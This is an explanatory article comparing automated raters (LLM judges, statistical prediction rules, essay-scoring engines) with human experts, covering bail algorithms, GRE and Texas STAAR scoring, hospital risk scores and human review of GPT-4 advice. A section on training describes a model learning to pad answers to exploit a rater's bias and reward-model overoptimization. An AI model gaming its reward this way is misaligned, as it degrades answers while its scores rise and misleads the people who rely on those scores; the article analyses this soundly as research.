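A positive *α* pushes the activations towards those produced by the cue, and the judge then lowered its score for an original answer even though the text contained no cue. A negative *α* pushes them the other way, and the judge then scored an answer containing the cue close to what it had scored without it. The researchers tested this with three kinds of unfavourable cue.

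Any large disturbance might change the score, so the researchers also tried random directions of the same size. These had at most about a tenth of the effect of the cue's own direction. The direction for a different cue had about half the effect, which suggests that the cues work through partly shared mechanisms.

The activations can also help predict when a score is bad. The researchers trained a simple predictor on them and tested it on three sets of questions that they hadn't used in training. Given one answer that the judge had marked down because of a cue and one that it had scored fairly, the predictor ranked the two correctly 82% of the time. An LLM that read only the text was correct 63% of the time.

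These interventions show that changing the activations is enough to change the score. Xu and colleagues don't claim that a cue affects a judge only in this way. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model. Finding the directions also requires access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial LLMs don't have.

A "fair" score here is the one the same judge gave the answer before the researchers added the cue. If the judge was already 2 points more severe than experts, reversing the cue's effect would still leave it 2 points too severe. The study explains part of how a judge's score changes, but not why its usual score differs from an expert's.

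### From a cue's effect to the gap with experts

A cue's effect on the offset depends on how common the cue is and whether experts respond to it too. If padding an essay raises an LLM's mark by 4 points and an expert's by 1, and half of all essays are padded, padding adds 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 points to the offset. Reviewer notes had a large effect in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but they add nothing to an exam's offset because exam scripts don't come with them.

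Most of these experiments measure only the effect on the automated rater. A plausible explanation of a wrong answer might mislead experts as well, making both ratings too high without creating much of a gap between them. To find out, researchers would need to show the two versions of the item to different experts, so that nobody noticed the change.

Data from ordinary use make it hard to tell whether a rater is responding to style or to the quality of the research. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) examined 99,277 articles from the UK research assessment. In many fields, the length and complexity of an abstract correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's score than with the experts' average score for the department. Some of that difference is inevitable, because departmental averages correlate weakly with almost anything about a single abstract. Complex abstracts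 may also describe better research. To test whether style itself affects the scores, researchers could rewrite the abstracts in plainer language and have both ChatGPT and experts score them again.

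## Studies that check both raters against what happened later

When an automated rater rates more harshly than experts, either could be wrong, and later results can sometimes show which. Suppose experts estimate that 70% of a set of published findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the experiments, and an automated rater estimates 60%. If 610 of 1,000 findings hold up, the automated rater was nearly right and the experts were too generous. A smaller set might not show which rater was closer. If 61 of 100 findings hold up, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 51% to 71%, which includes both estimates.

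This check works because both raters gave their scores in the same units as the outcome. An essay mark of 62 or a three-star rating doesn't predict a particular quantity, so a later outcome can only show whether items with higher scores tended to do better. Most outcome studies use scores like these, so they can show which rater better distinguishes good items from bad ones, but not whether either is too severe or too lenient.

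Studies that check both raters against later outcomes are still a good test of tacit knowledge. If experts know useful things that aren't in the file, and use them well, they should predict outcomes better than a rater that makes equally good use of the file alone.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished collecting information from combining it, and asked whether a person or a fixed rule combines it better. The information can include human observations, since a psychologist's impression of a patient can go into a formula as a number. Meehl found about 20 studies in which clinicians and a rule had predicted the same outcome, such as success in training, reoffending or recovery from mental illness. The rule did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one.

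A rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, and its weights usually come from the outcomes of earlier cases. Clinicians may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and many never learn how their patients fared.

Grove and Meehl's later *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 studies. Rules were clearly better in 64, clinicians were clearly better in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results statistically and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rules' advantage didn't depend on the type of judge or the judge's experience.

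The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl suspected a mixture of chance and the extra information that clinicians often had. But extra information didn't reliably help. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, where one would expect them to learn things that a file leaves out.

### Bail decisions and selective labels

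*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with the New York City judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. State law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the study's main outcome was failure to appear.

The researchers trained the algorithm on defendants whom judges had released. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age to estimate the probability of failing to appear. Testing it was harder because of the selective-labels problem, which arises when the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone observes. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Using the outcomes of similar defendants who were released could be misleading, since judges see things that aren't in the data. For example,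 a judge might release a young man whose family has come to the courtroom and jail another with the same record who is alone. The first man's return to court would be weak evidence of what the second would have done.

Differences between judges make it possible to compare an algorithm with a judge without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, 15 of whom fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80, 13 of whom fail to appear. The algorithm then chooses 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80 released, the same number as the strict judge. If 5 of those 10 are among the 15 who failed to appear, 10 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 13, so the algorithm has chosen better.

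The algorithm's choices were better than the judges' on the real cases. The extra people whom strict judges jailed weren't consistently the riskiest. Judges released about half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated ranking all defendants by predicted risk and releasing the lowest-risk first. This could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed and has to estimate what they would have done. The comparison between judges can only test choices about which additional defendants to jail.

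Judges may also care about outcomes the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime or racial inequality, and could reasonably accept more missed court dates to reduce them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that the simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities.

The selective-labels problem affects many other automated raters. An employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring her, and a funder rarely finds out what a rejected project would have achieved. If a rater is too harsh on applicants with little documentation, its mistakes are mostly among the people it rejected, whose outcomes nobody checks.

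### When experts' extra information helps

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. Its predictions reflect the judges' usual policy and leave out other influences on the day, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood. Decisions based on these predictions were better than the judges' actual decisions, so the unrecorded influences made decisions worse on average, even though some of them may have been useful knowledge.

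The average hides differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to use relevant private information more and overreact less to striking events. Private information can therefore be valuable, even though pooling all experts may make it look worthless. But an organisation can't assume that its own experts are in the best tenth.

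Algorithms don't always predict better than people. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, draws on over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it is no more accurate than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes a setting where people and a model were about equally accurate, and cautions that algorithms aren't necessarily more accurate when the future is very uncertain.

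Most of the statistical rules in this literature were fitted to past outcomes of the kind they predict, unlike an LLM judge with a rubric in its prompt. Their success is therefore better evidence for trained predictors than for LLM judges.

### Predicting neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs and human experts on abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract, with a substantially different result but the same background and methods. Given both versions of 200 abstracts, 171 human experts picked the real one 63.4% of the time. Experts in the top fifth for self-reported knowledge of the subject reached 66.2%. The LLMs averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts.

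The researchers measured how well each LLM predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted version as its choice, instead of asking it a question, as one would with an LLM judge. Models that developers had tuned for conversation did worse than the originals. Most LLM judges are conversational models, so the 81.4% may overstate how well a judge of that generation would have done.

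A model could also succeed because it had already read the paper. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for text that a model found easy to predict but that an ordinary compression program couldn't shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts didn't. However, for models with public training data, articles in the data looked much like articles outside it, so the check can't reliably detect a paper that a model has read once or twice. It is more reassuring that some of the models had training data that definitely excluded the test abstracts, and that the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, even though drafts of the early ones had been available for longer.

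A harder problem is that scientists write abstracts after they know their results. If a drug improved memory, the opening sentences will probably explain why it might. The LLMs did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between versions, which shows that they used the rest of the abstract, where there may be hints of this kind. The experts saw the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but predicting a result from a research plan is a different task.

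Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider the task too easy in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, noting that even a small tuned model scores over 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well, so a model can evidently succeed without reading the way a person does. But reversed text still preserves which methods and findings tend to occur together, and those patterns could be what a good forecaster needs.

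The LLMs and the experts also struggled with different abstracts. How difficult an abstract was for an LLM correlated only .15 with how difficult it was for experts, compared with .75 between one LLM and another. Noise in the experts' answers lowers the first figure, but the size of the gap suggests that people and models make partly different mistakes, so combining their answers might work better than using either alone.

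### Predicting which research idea will work

In a harder test, Wen and colleagues asked raters to compare two methods for achieving a goal in AI research, such as getting around a chatbot's safety training. Raters saw descriptions of the goal and methods, but no results, and predicted which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the original paper. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

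| Test | Pairs | Tuned system | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | Not tested |
| Five topics in language research | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | Not tested |

The figure in the middle row is for the majority votes of five groups of five researchers, one group per topic. The difference between 64.4% and 48.9% is seven pairs. The system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, so the claim that it beats experts "by a large margin" is premature.

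The evidence that the experts did badly is somewhat stronger. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people guessing would each do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. Wen and colleagues also report 60% accuracy for the best expert on each topic. However, they chose the best expert using the same pairs, and the best of five people guessing on nine pairs would average about 69%. The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, but would presumably think harder before committing months to an idea.

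To keep the system from seeing the answers, the researchers required at least one idea in every test pair to date from after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only older papers. They also tested whether the system took shortcuts, such as picking the newer idea, since authors usually publish methods that beat older ones. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and it remained reliable when the researchers added the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 69%, on average, when superficial features pointed to the wrong answer, so it probably relied partly on such features.

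The unpublished ideas are the best safeguard, because no model could have read about them. But the system got only 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%), which is compatible with guessing. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing method. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the existing method won, so we can't compare the system's accuracy with that of always picking the existing method.

Untuned GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and Wen and colleagues raised this by about 25 percentage points by tuning the model on outcomes alone. When they instead tuned it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, accuracy fell slightly, to about 48%. The paper describes the untuned score as no better than guessing, which slightly understates the model's performance. The researchers asked each model about every pair of ideas twice, with the order reversed, and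 counted only pairs that it got right both times, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found a similar pattern with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model tuned on results was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for untuned GPT-5. A version trained to explain its predictions reached 71.4%. Learning from examples seems to capture something here that written reasons miss, much as experts' explanations leave out part of their skill.

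The tuned model's advantage over GPT-5 may partly reflect familiarity with particular leaderboards, because its training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years. Mule and colleagues therefore also tested it on ideas from other fields, dating from 2024 or later, and report that its skill carried over. They didn't test human experts. The two methods in a pair also often came from different papers, so one may have won because its authors had more data or computing power. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only methods from the same paper.

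### Ratings before and after the work

Experts' ratings can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea for language research that experts had already scored as a proposal. An LLM had written 24 of the ideas and human researchers had written the other 19. The recruits spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. All scores are out of 10.

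| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness is the most informative criterion, because reviewers first predicted whether the method would work and later saw whether it had. Their predictions for human ideas were right on average, but those for LLM ideas were 1.9 points too high. An LLM judge that reproduced the experts' first scores would have made the same mistake. A judge that scored the LLM ideas 1.9 points lower would have seemed too harsh compared with those first scores, but its average would have matched the average of the later scores.

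Reviewers often assumed from the proposals that the experiments would succeed, but noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs in the finished papers. LLM proposals also called for more than anyone could deliver in three months. In six cases, the researchers carrying out the idea used an automated evaluation instead of the expensive study with human participants in the proposal, but leaving out those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

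The second group of reviewers may have been harsher, since the overall scores for human ideas also fell. But the same group reviewed both kinds of ideas, so harshness can't explain why the LLM ideas' overall scores fell 1.3 points more. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because the team assigned ideas at random instead of picking those with the highest scores. The LLM ideas' scores clearly fell further, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between human and LLM ideas isn't statistically significant.

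First scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. Most correlations between the scores before and after were weak, and the LLM ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up slightly less exciting than the others. Wen and colleagues' unpublished pairs came from the same collection of ideas, so the two studies together suggest that experts find it very hard to judge this kind of research in advance. Both studies concern AI research, and Si and colleagues used only ideas for new ways of prompting LLMs. Experts may do better in fields where methods change more slowly.

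### Outcomes that measure something else

The final scores in that study are still experts' opinions, though better-informed ones. Researchers who want a more objective measure often use citations, but work that is already visible gets cited more. Suppose two articles are equally good, but one comes from a famous laboratory and gets 60 citations while the other gets 20. An expert who rates them equally will look less accurate than an automated rater that adds points for the laboratory's name. Measured by citations, the LLM that favoured economics papers from prestigious institutions could look more accurate because of its bias.

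Journal rank has the same weakness. It also isn't really an external outcome, because editors and reviewers decide where an article appears. Comparing an automated rater with journal rank therefore mostly tests whether the rater agrees with a different set of experts.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, compared models with both experts and citations. They used H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend articles. LLMs used titles and abstracts to separate articles with at least three recommendations from articles with none, with over 80% accuracy. They were right less than half the time when predicting whether an expert had rated an article good, very good or excellent, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Their correlations with citations were positive but moderate. Showing a model similar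 articles with experts' ratings sometimes brought it closer to the experts without consistently bringing it closer to citations, so expert ratings and citations measure partly different things.

Recommendations and citations are both imperfect measures of quality. An article without recommendations may be good work that no recommender happened to read, and a recommendation can itself attract citations. Many of the articles were years old, so the models could have learned from later writing which ones became well known. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that citations arrive late, vary by field and reflect merit only imperfectly. Even if GPT-5 Pro's generous ratings of economics papers turned out to predict citations better than the ratings from The Unjournal's experts, that wouldn't show that the model's ratings were better measures of quality.

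Benchmark results are harder to dispute, but they measure only performance. Researchers may learn less from a method that wins by half a point than from an interesting failure. Published results also have a selective labels problem, because they mostly cover ideas that someone thought worth trying and that worked well enough to write up.

Sometimes the score changes the outcome. If a triage system rates a patient as an emergency and doctors treat him promptly, he may recover fully, and his record will look like that of someone who was never in danger. A hospital that checked urgency scores against recovery could conclude that its most accurate warnings were too severe. It would be better to check them against something that early treatment can't alter, such as a blood test taken on arrival. A funder could instead support a few low-scoring proposals, chosen at random, and see how they turn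 out.

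## What has happened where automated ratings decide or advise

Suppose experts' scores on an exam follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and an automated rater gives every script 5 points less than the experts would. If the pass mark is 60, half of the candidates pass on the experts' scores but only 31% pass on the automated ones, because everyone the experts would score between 60 and 65 fails. With a higher pass mark, the automated rater would fail a larger share of the candidates the experts would pass.

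| Pass mark | Pass on expert scores | Pass on automated scores | Share of deserving candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 18% |
| 60 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 70 | 16% | 7% | 58% |
| 80 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 73% |

If an automated rater scores every candidate 5 points too low, an organisation that knows this can lower its pass mark by 5 points. An organisation with a fixed number of places doesn't need to, because a uniform offset leaves the order of candidates unchanged. But a bias that differs between groups still affects who gets a place. If the rater scores half of the applicants 5 points too low and the rest accurately, a funder that accepts the top 10% overall will accept about 6% of the first group and 14% of the second, even though the two groups are equally good.

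### GRE essays

The testing company ETS has studied this kind of differential bias in its essay-scoring engine, e-rater, using the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared e-rater's scores with those of human raters by gender, ethnicity and country of origin. The average scores were almost identical for most groups, with the notable exception of test-takers from mainland China, whose essays e-rater scored higher than the human raters did.

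ETS then looked for the causes in two studies, *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) and the longer *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018). The human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A human rater might therefore give an essay that doesn't answer the question no more than a 3, however good its grammar, whereas in a weighted sum good grammar can make up for a weak argument. The later study also considered "shell text", which candidates can memorise and fit to almost any question. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, that study also found e-rater less severe than human raters on language.

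As a safeguard, ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check on the human score. If e-rater and the human rater roughly agree, the human score stands. If they don't, a second person reads the essay, and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) examines this arrangement.

This keeps most, but not all, of the engine's bias out of the result. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, half of human raters give it a 3 and the other half give it a 5, and a gap of more than one point between the human and e-rater triggers a second human reading. If e-rater gives the essay a 4, nobody reads it again and the average result is 4. If e-rater gives it a 5, essays with a human 3 get a second reading, which raises their average to 3.5, while those with a human 5 keep their score. The average result is then 4.25,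 so a quarter of the engine's one-point bias reaches candidates even though its score is not counted in the result.

### Essay scoring in Texas

In Texas, the engine's score usually counts. The Texas Education Agency began using an engine in December 2023 to score written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), after a redesign that gave the tests six to seven times as many open-ended questions. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the engine was trained on 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, and the agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000. The agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

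STAAR scores largely determine the A–F ratings of Texas schools and districts. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) reports that eight districts were due to spend the coming school year under state control, six of them because of repeated failing ratings.

The first results caused an outcry over zeros. In spring 2023, before automated scoring, a quarter of high-school students got zero on their essays (19% of first-time takers and half of retakers), according to Defender Network. After the change, 70% got zero on the English I essay and around 80% on English II. The agency replied that many students in the first automated round were retaking the exam. That can explain only part of the rise, because even a group made up entirely of retakers would have had about 50% zeros at the spring rate. A harsher engine, a harder question or weaker retakers could account for the rest. ESC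 Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, defends the zeros as correct in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, on the grounds that students had written off-topic answers or none at all.

The best evidence on the engine's severity is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9.7 million answers from the following spring. The engine alone scored 71.8% of them. People scored the rest, which included a random sample of about 10%, some unusual answers, and those for which the engine's confidence rating was lowest. A person's score always replaced the engine's.

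On the random sample, the offset for every question was within the agency's limit of 0.15 standard deviations. The largest was on a third-grade question worth two points, where the engine was 0.10 points too lenient. On essays, the engine was most severe on third-grade spelling and grammar, where it scored 0.15 points out of 4 too low. The agency also checked the offsets for girls and boys, Black, Latino and white students, poorer students and those still learning English. Averaged over each type of question, no group's offset exceeded 0.05 standard deviations. These results are much better than those of most LLM judges in earlier sections, as one would expect from an engine that the agency retrains each year on that year's human-scored answers. They don't show that the December 2023 scores were accurate, though, because those came from different models.

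The results were quite different for the low-confidence answers. The engine scored spelling and grammar on the English I essay 0.44 points out of 4 lower than people did, and ideas on the fourth-grade essay 0.43 points out of 6 higher. Its scores also varied less than human scores on both criteria for all eight essays, by about a fifth on average, compared with 2% or 3% on the random sample. This fits the theory of shrinkage. People rescored all of the low-confidence answers, so the errors didn't reach students.

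### What the Texas appeals show

A Texas school district that disagrees with a STAAR score can ask for a person to rescore the test. The district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises, and rescoring can't lower a score. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests for reading tests grew from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, or about 21% of those submitted.

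Even an unbiased engine could produce a figure like that. In the agency's own study, two human readers gave the same essay different scores on a criterion between 26% and 40% of the time. If a new reader is as likely to score higher as lower, 13% to 20% of essays would gain on each criterion just from being read again, while essays scored lower would keep their old score. Districts also choose the tests that they think deserve more.

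Human scorers had assigned 42% of the raised scores, although they score only about a quarter of answers. If districts appealed against both kinds of score equally often, human scores were roughly twice as likely to be raised as the engine's. But the engine sends people the answers it can't score confidently, which are harder to score, so this doesn't show that the human scorers were worse.

In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Nearly 40% of the students gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded, compared with 28% in all grades. Ordinary disagreement between readers wouldn't produce so many increases, so the original scoring of those essays was probably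 too severe, whether a person or a machine did it.

The scoring guide may have made the errors bigger. Under the guide, an essay that gets zero for ideas also gets zero for spelling and grammar. If two readers each give an essay 1 out of 3 for ideas and 2 out of 2 for spelling and grammar, it earns 6 points out of 10. A rater that scores ideas one point lower would give the same essay a total of zero.

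The share of appeals that changed a score still varied by grade in 2026. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district reports that 29% of its 452 appeals in grades 3 to 8 changed a score, compared with 8% of its 145 appeals in high-school English.

The agency usually replies that the changes are a tiny share of all scores. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) puts them at less than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers. But districts appealed only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests, so this figure is a minimum, not an error rate. The agency makes a better argument in its letter to the superintendent of Alpine, a small district where 37% of appeals succeeded. It says appeals succeed against both human and machine scores because judging writing is inherently variable.

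A Texas court accepted much the same argument in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the state's ratings. The judge wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. That is true of any single essay, but it is less convincing when most of the rescored tests in a whole grade receive higher scores, unless the rescorers are unusually generous.

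A point or two can matter a lot to students. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 appeals succeeded, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of the seven no longer had to take remedial classes, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

A much simpler scoring system caused more corrections in 2026 than the appeals did. Students answer some reading questions with a number, word or phrase, and the agency's experts review the answers that don't fit the original scoring rules. About 27,200 students gained credit this way, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The agency's example was accepting "ferst" for "first". The essay engine had scored none of these answers. The rescoring raised the ratings of five districts and nine schools, including a Galveston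 middle school that had originally received a D.

### A fault in Massachusetts

Comparing average scores can miss some scoring errors. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault in 2025 gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state exams. Even if each of those essays had lost 6 points out of 7, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

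A teacher in Lowell found the scoring problem by reading her students' essays during the period when districts can query preliminary results. According to a summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, one essay had received 0 out of 7 and deserved a 6. The contractor then rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others. The state described the problem as temporary and said it affected only one or two students in each of 145 districts.

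### Health care and hiring

The best-documented case outside education is a score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied it at a large American teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs over the next year as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

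The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally ill patients had had an equal chance of selection, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the cost predictions couldn't have revealed this differential bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

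The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% smaller.

Hiring has produced many disputes but little good public data. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, alleges that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminated against him because of his age, among other things, when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. The company denies discrimination and says that its customers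 make the hiring decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated. Comparing the tools with experts would require recruiters' own ratings of the same applications, including the rejected ones.

### When AI systems rate AI

AI companies also use automated ratings to describe their own progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It noted that its own models made these ratings.

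A share like this depends on the cut score, which is how independently Claude must work to count as leading. Suppose the independence of the work follows a normal distribution and the rater is too lenient by half a standard deviation. A reported 26% would then correspond to about 13% by the experts' standard, and a reported 1% to about 0.2%. The rise would still be large. A change in the rating model between the two dates would be more worrying, because versions of Claude differed so much in how severely they rated the Brazilian essays. Having staff rate a sample from each month, without seeing the model's ratings, would show how much of the change was real.

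Bias can do more lasting harm when developers use the scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to a question, a rater scores them, and the training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Many methods compare each score with the average for the group. If a rater adds the same amount *b* to every score, it makes no difference:

(score + *b*) − (average + *b*) = score − average

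A rater that is 20 points too severe on every answer doesn't by itself distort a model's training, because the offset cancels out when answers are compared. A bias that favors some answers over others doesn't cancel out. If experts would give a concise answer 70 and a padded one 68, but the rater adds 4 points for padding, the padded answer wins by 72 to 70 and the model learns to pad. As it pads more of its answers, its average score rises although the answers are getting worse. The rater's offset is also larger on the new answers than on the old ones, so an earlier check against experts will understate it.

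Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then generated many answers to each question and kept whichever one a small model liked best. The large model's score for the chosen answers changed roughly as follows:

improvement = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

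Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write, and *α* and *β* are positive constants. Improvement peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, even while the small model's scores keep rising. So an imitation accurate enough for mild selection can be harmful under strong selection. Using another model as the standard, rather than a panel of experts, made the experiment affordable, but it also means the results don't show where the peak would be for a real LLM judge.

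### Whether human review repairs the error

Organisations often answer complaints about automated scores by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how much difference that person makes. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose and normally rejects about half of the entries at the first screening.

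In spring 2024, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, mostly students, made about 3,000 decisions on 48 proposals for making health care fairer, picked at random from 531 entries. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: with no advice, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons. They had two and a half minutes per proposal, with an on-screen timer.

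GPT-4 passed 42% of the proposals, whereas unaided human screeners passed proposals 68% of the time. Much of that gap came from the researchers' rule for passing. GPT-4 gave each proposal a percentage on each criterion, and the researchers failed any proposal that scored below 75% on even one, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

The screeners' pass rate fell to 62% when they saw GPT-4's recommendations and to 57% when they also saw its reasons. If we take the unaided screeners as the standard, about a quarter of GPT-4's extra severity reached the final decisions when screeners saw only its recommendations, and about two-fifths when they also saw its reasons. Human review removed the rest. The effect was strongest where GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as overall quality, rather than checkable ones, such as whether a prototype existed.

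| GPT-4's recommendation | Pass rate without advice | Pass rate with recommendation | Pass rate with recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on checkable grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective grounds | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4's reasons made no clear difference on the checkable criteria, where screeners could look up the facts. On the subjective criteria, they lowered the pass rate by a further 11 or 12 points. People had mostly disagreed with GPT-4 about these proposals, but its plausible explanations changed many decisions.

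Overall, the advice affected experts about as much as non-experts, although reasons for passing a proposal mainly swayed the non-experts. Screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 on checkable failures when they had its reasons. But Lane and colleagues didn't assign people to click more, so those screeners may have been more sceptical to begin with.

The advice may not have made the decisions worse. Unaided screeners passed far more than the half that MIT Solve can usually take forward, and some said in interviews that they tend to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt. When outside judges rated the proposals, the screeners who had seen bare recommendations had chosen better ones than the unaided screeners or those who had seen the other version of the advice, which was more persuasive. The severe advice may therefore have corrected for the reviewers' leniency.

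Several screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's output. Texas already does something similar. People who score the answers that the engine passes on don't see its score, so it can't sway them. But they have to read every such answer in full, which cancels much of the savings expected from the engine.

Doctors in the health-care case saw the scores when they decided whom to enrol, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that they corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a better training label would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges who can overrule an algorithm mostly make its decisions worse, so more overruling would not solve the problem by itself.

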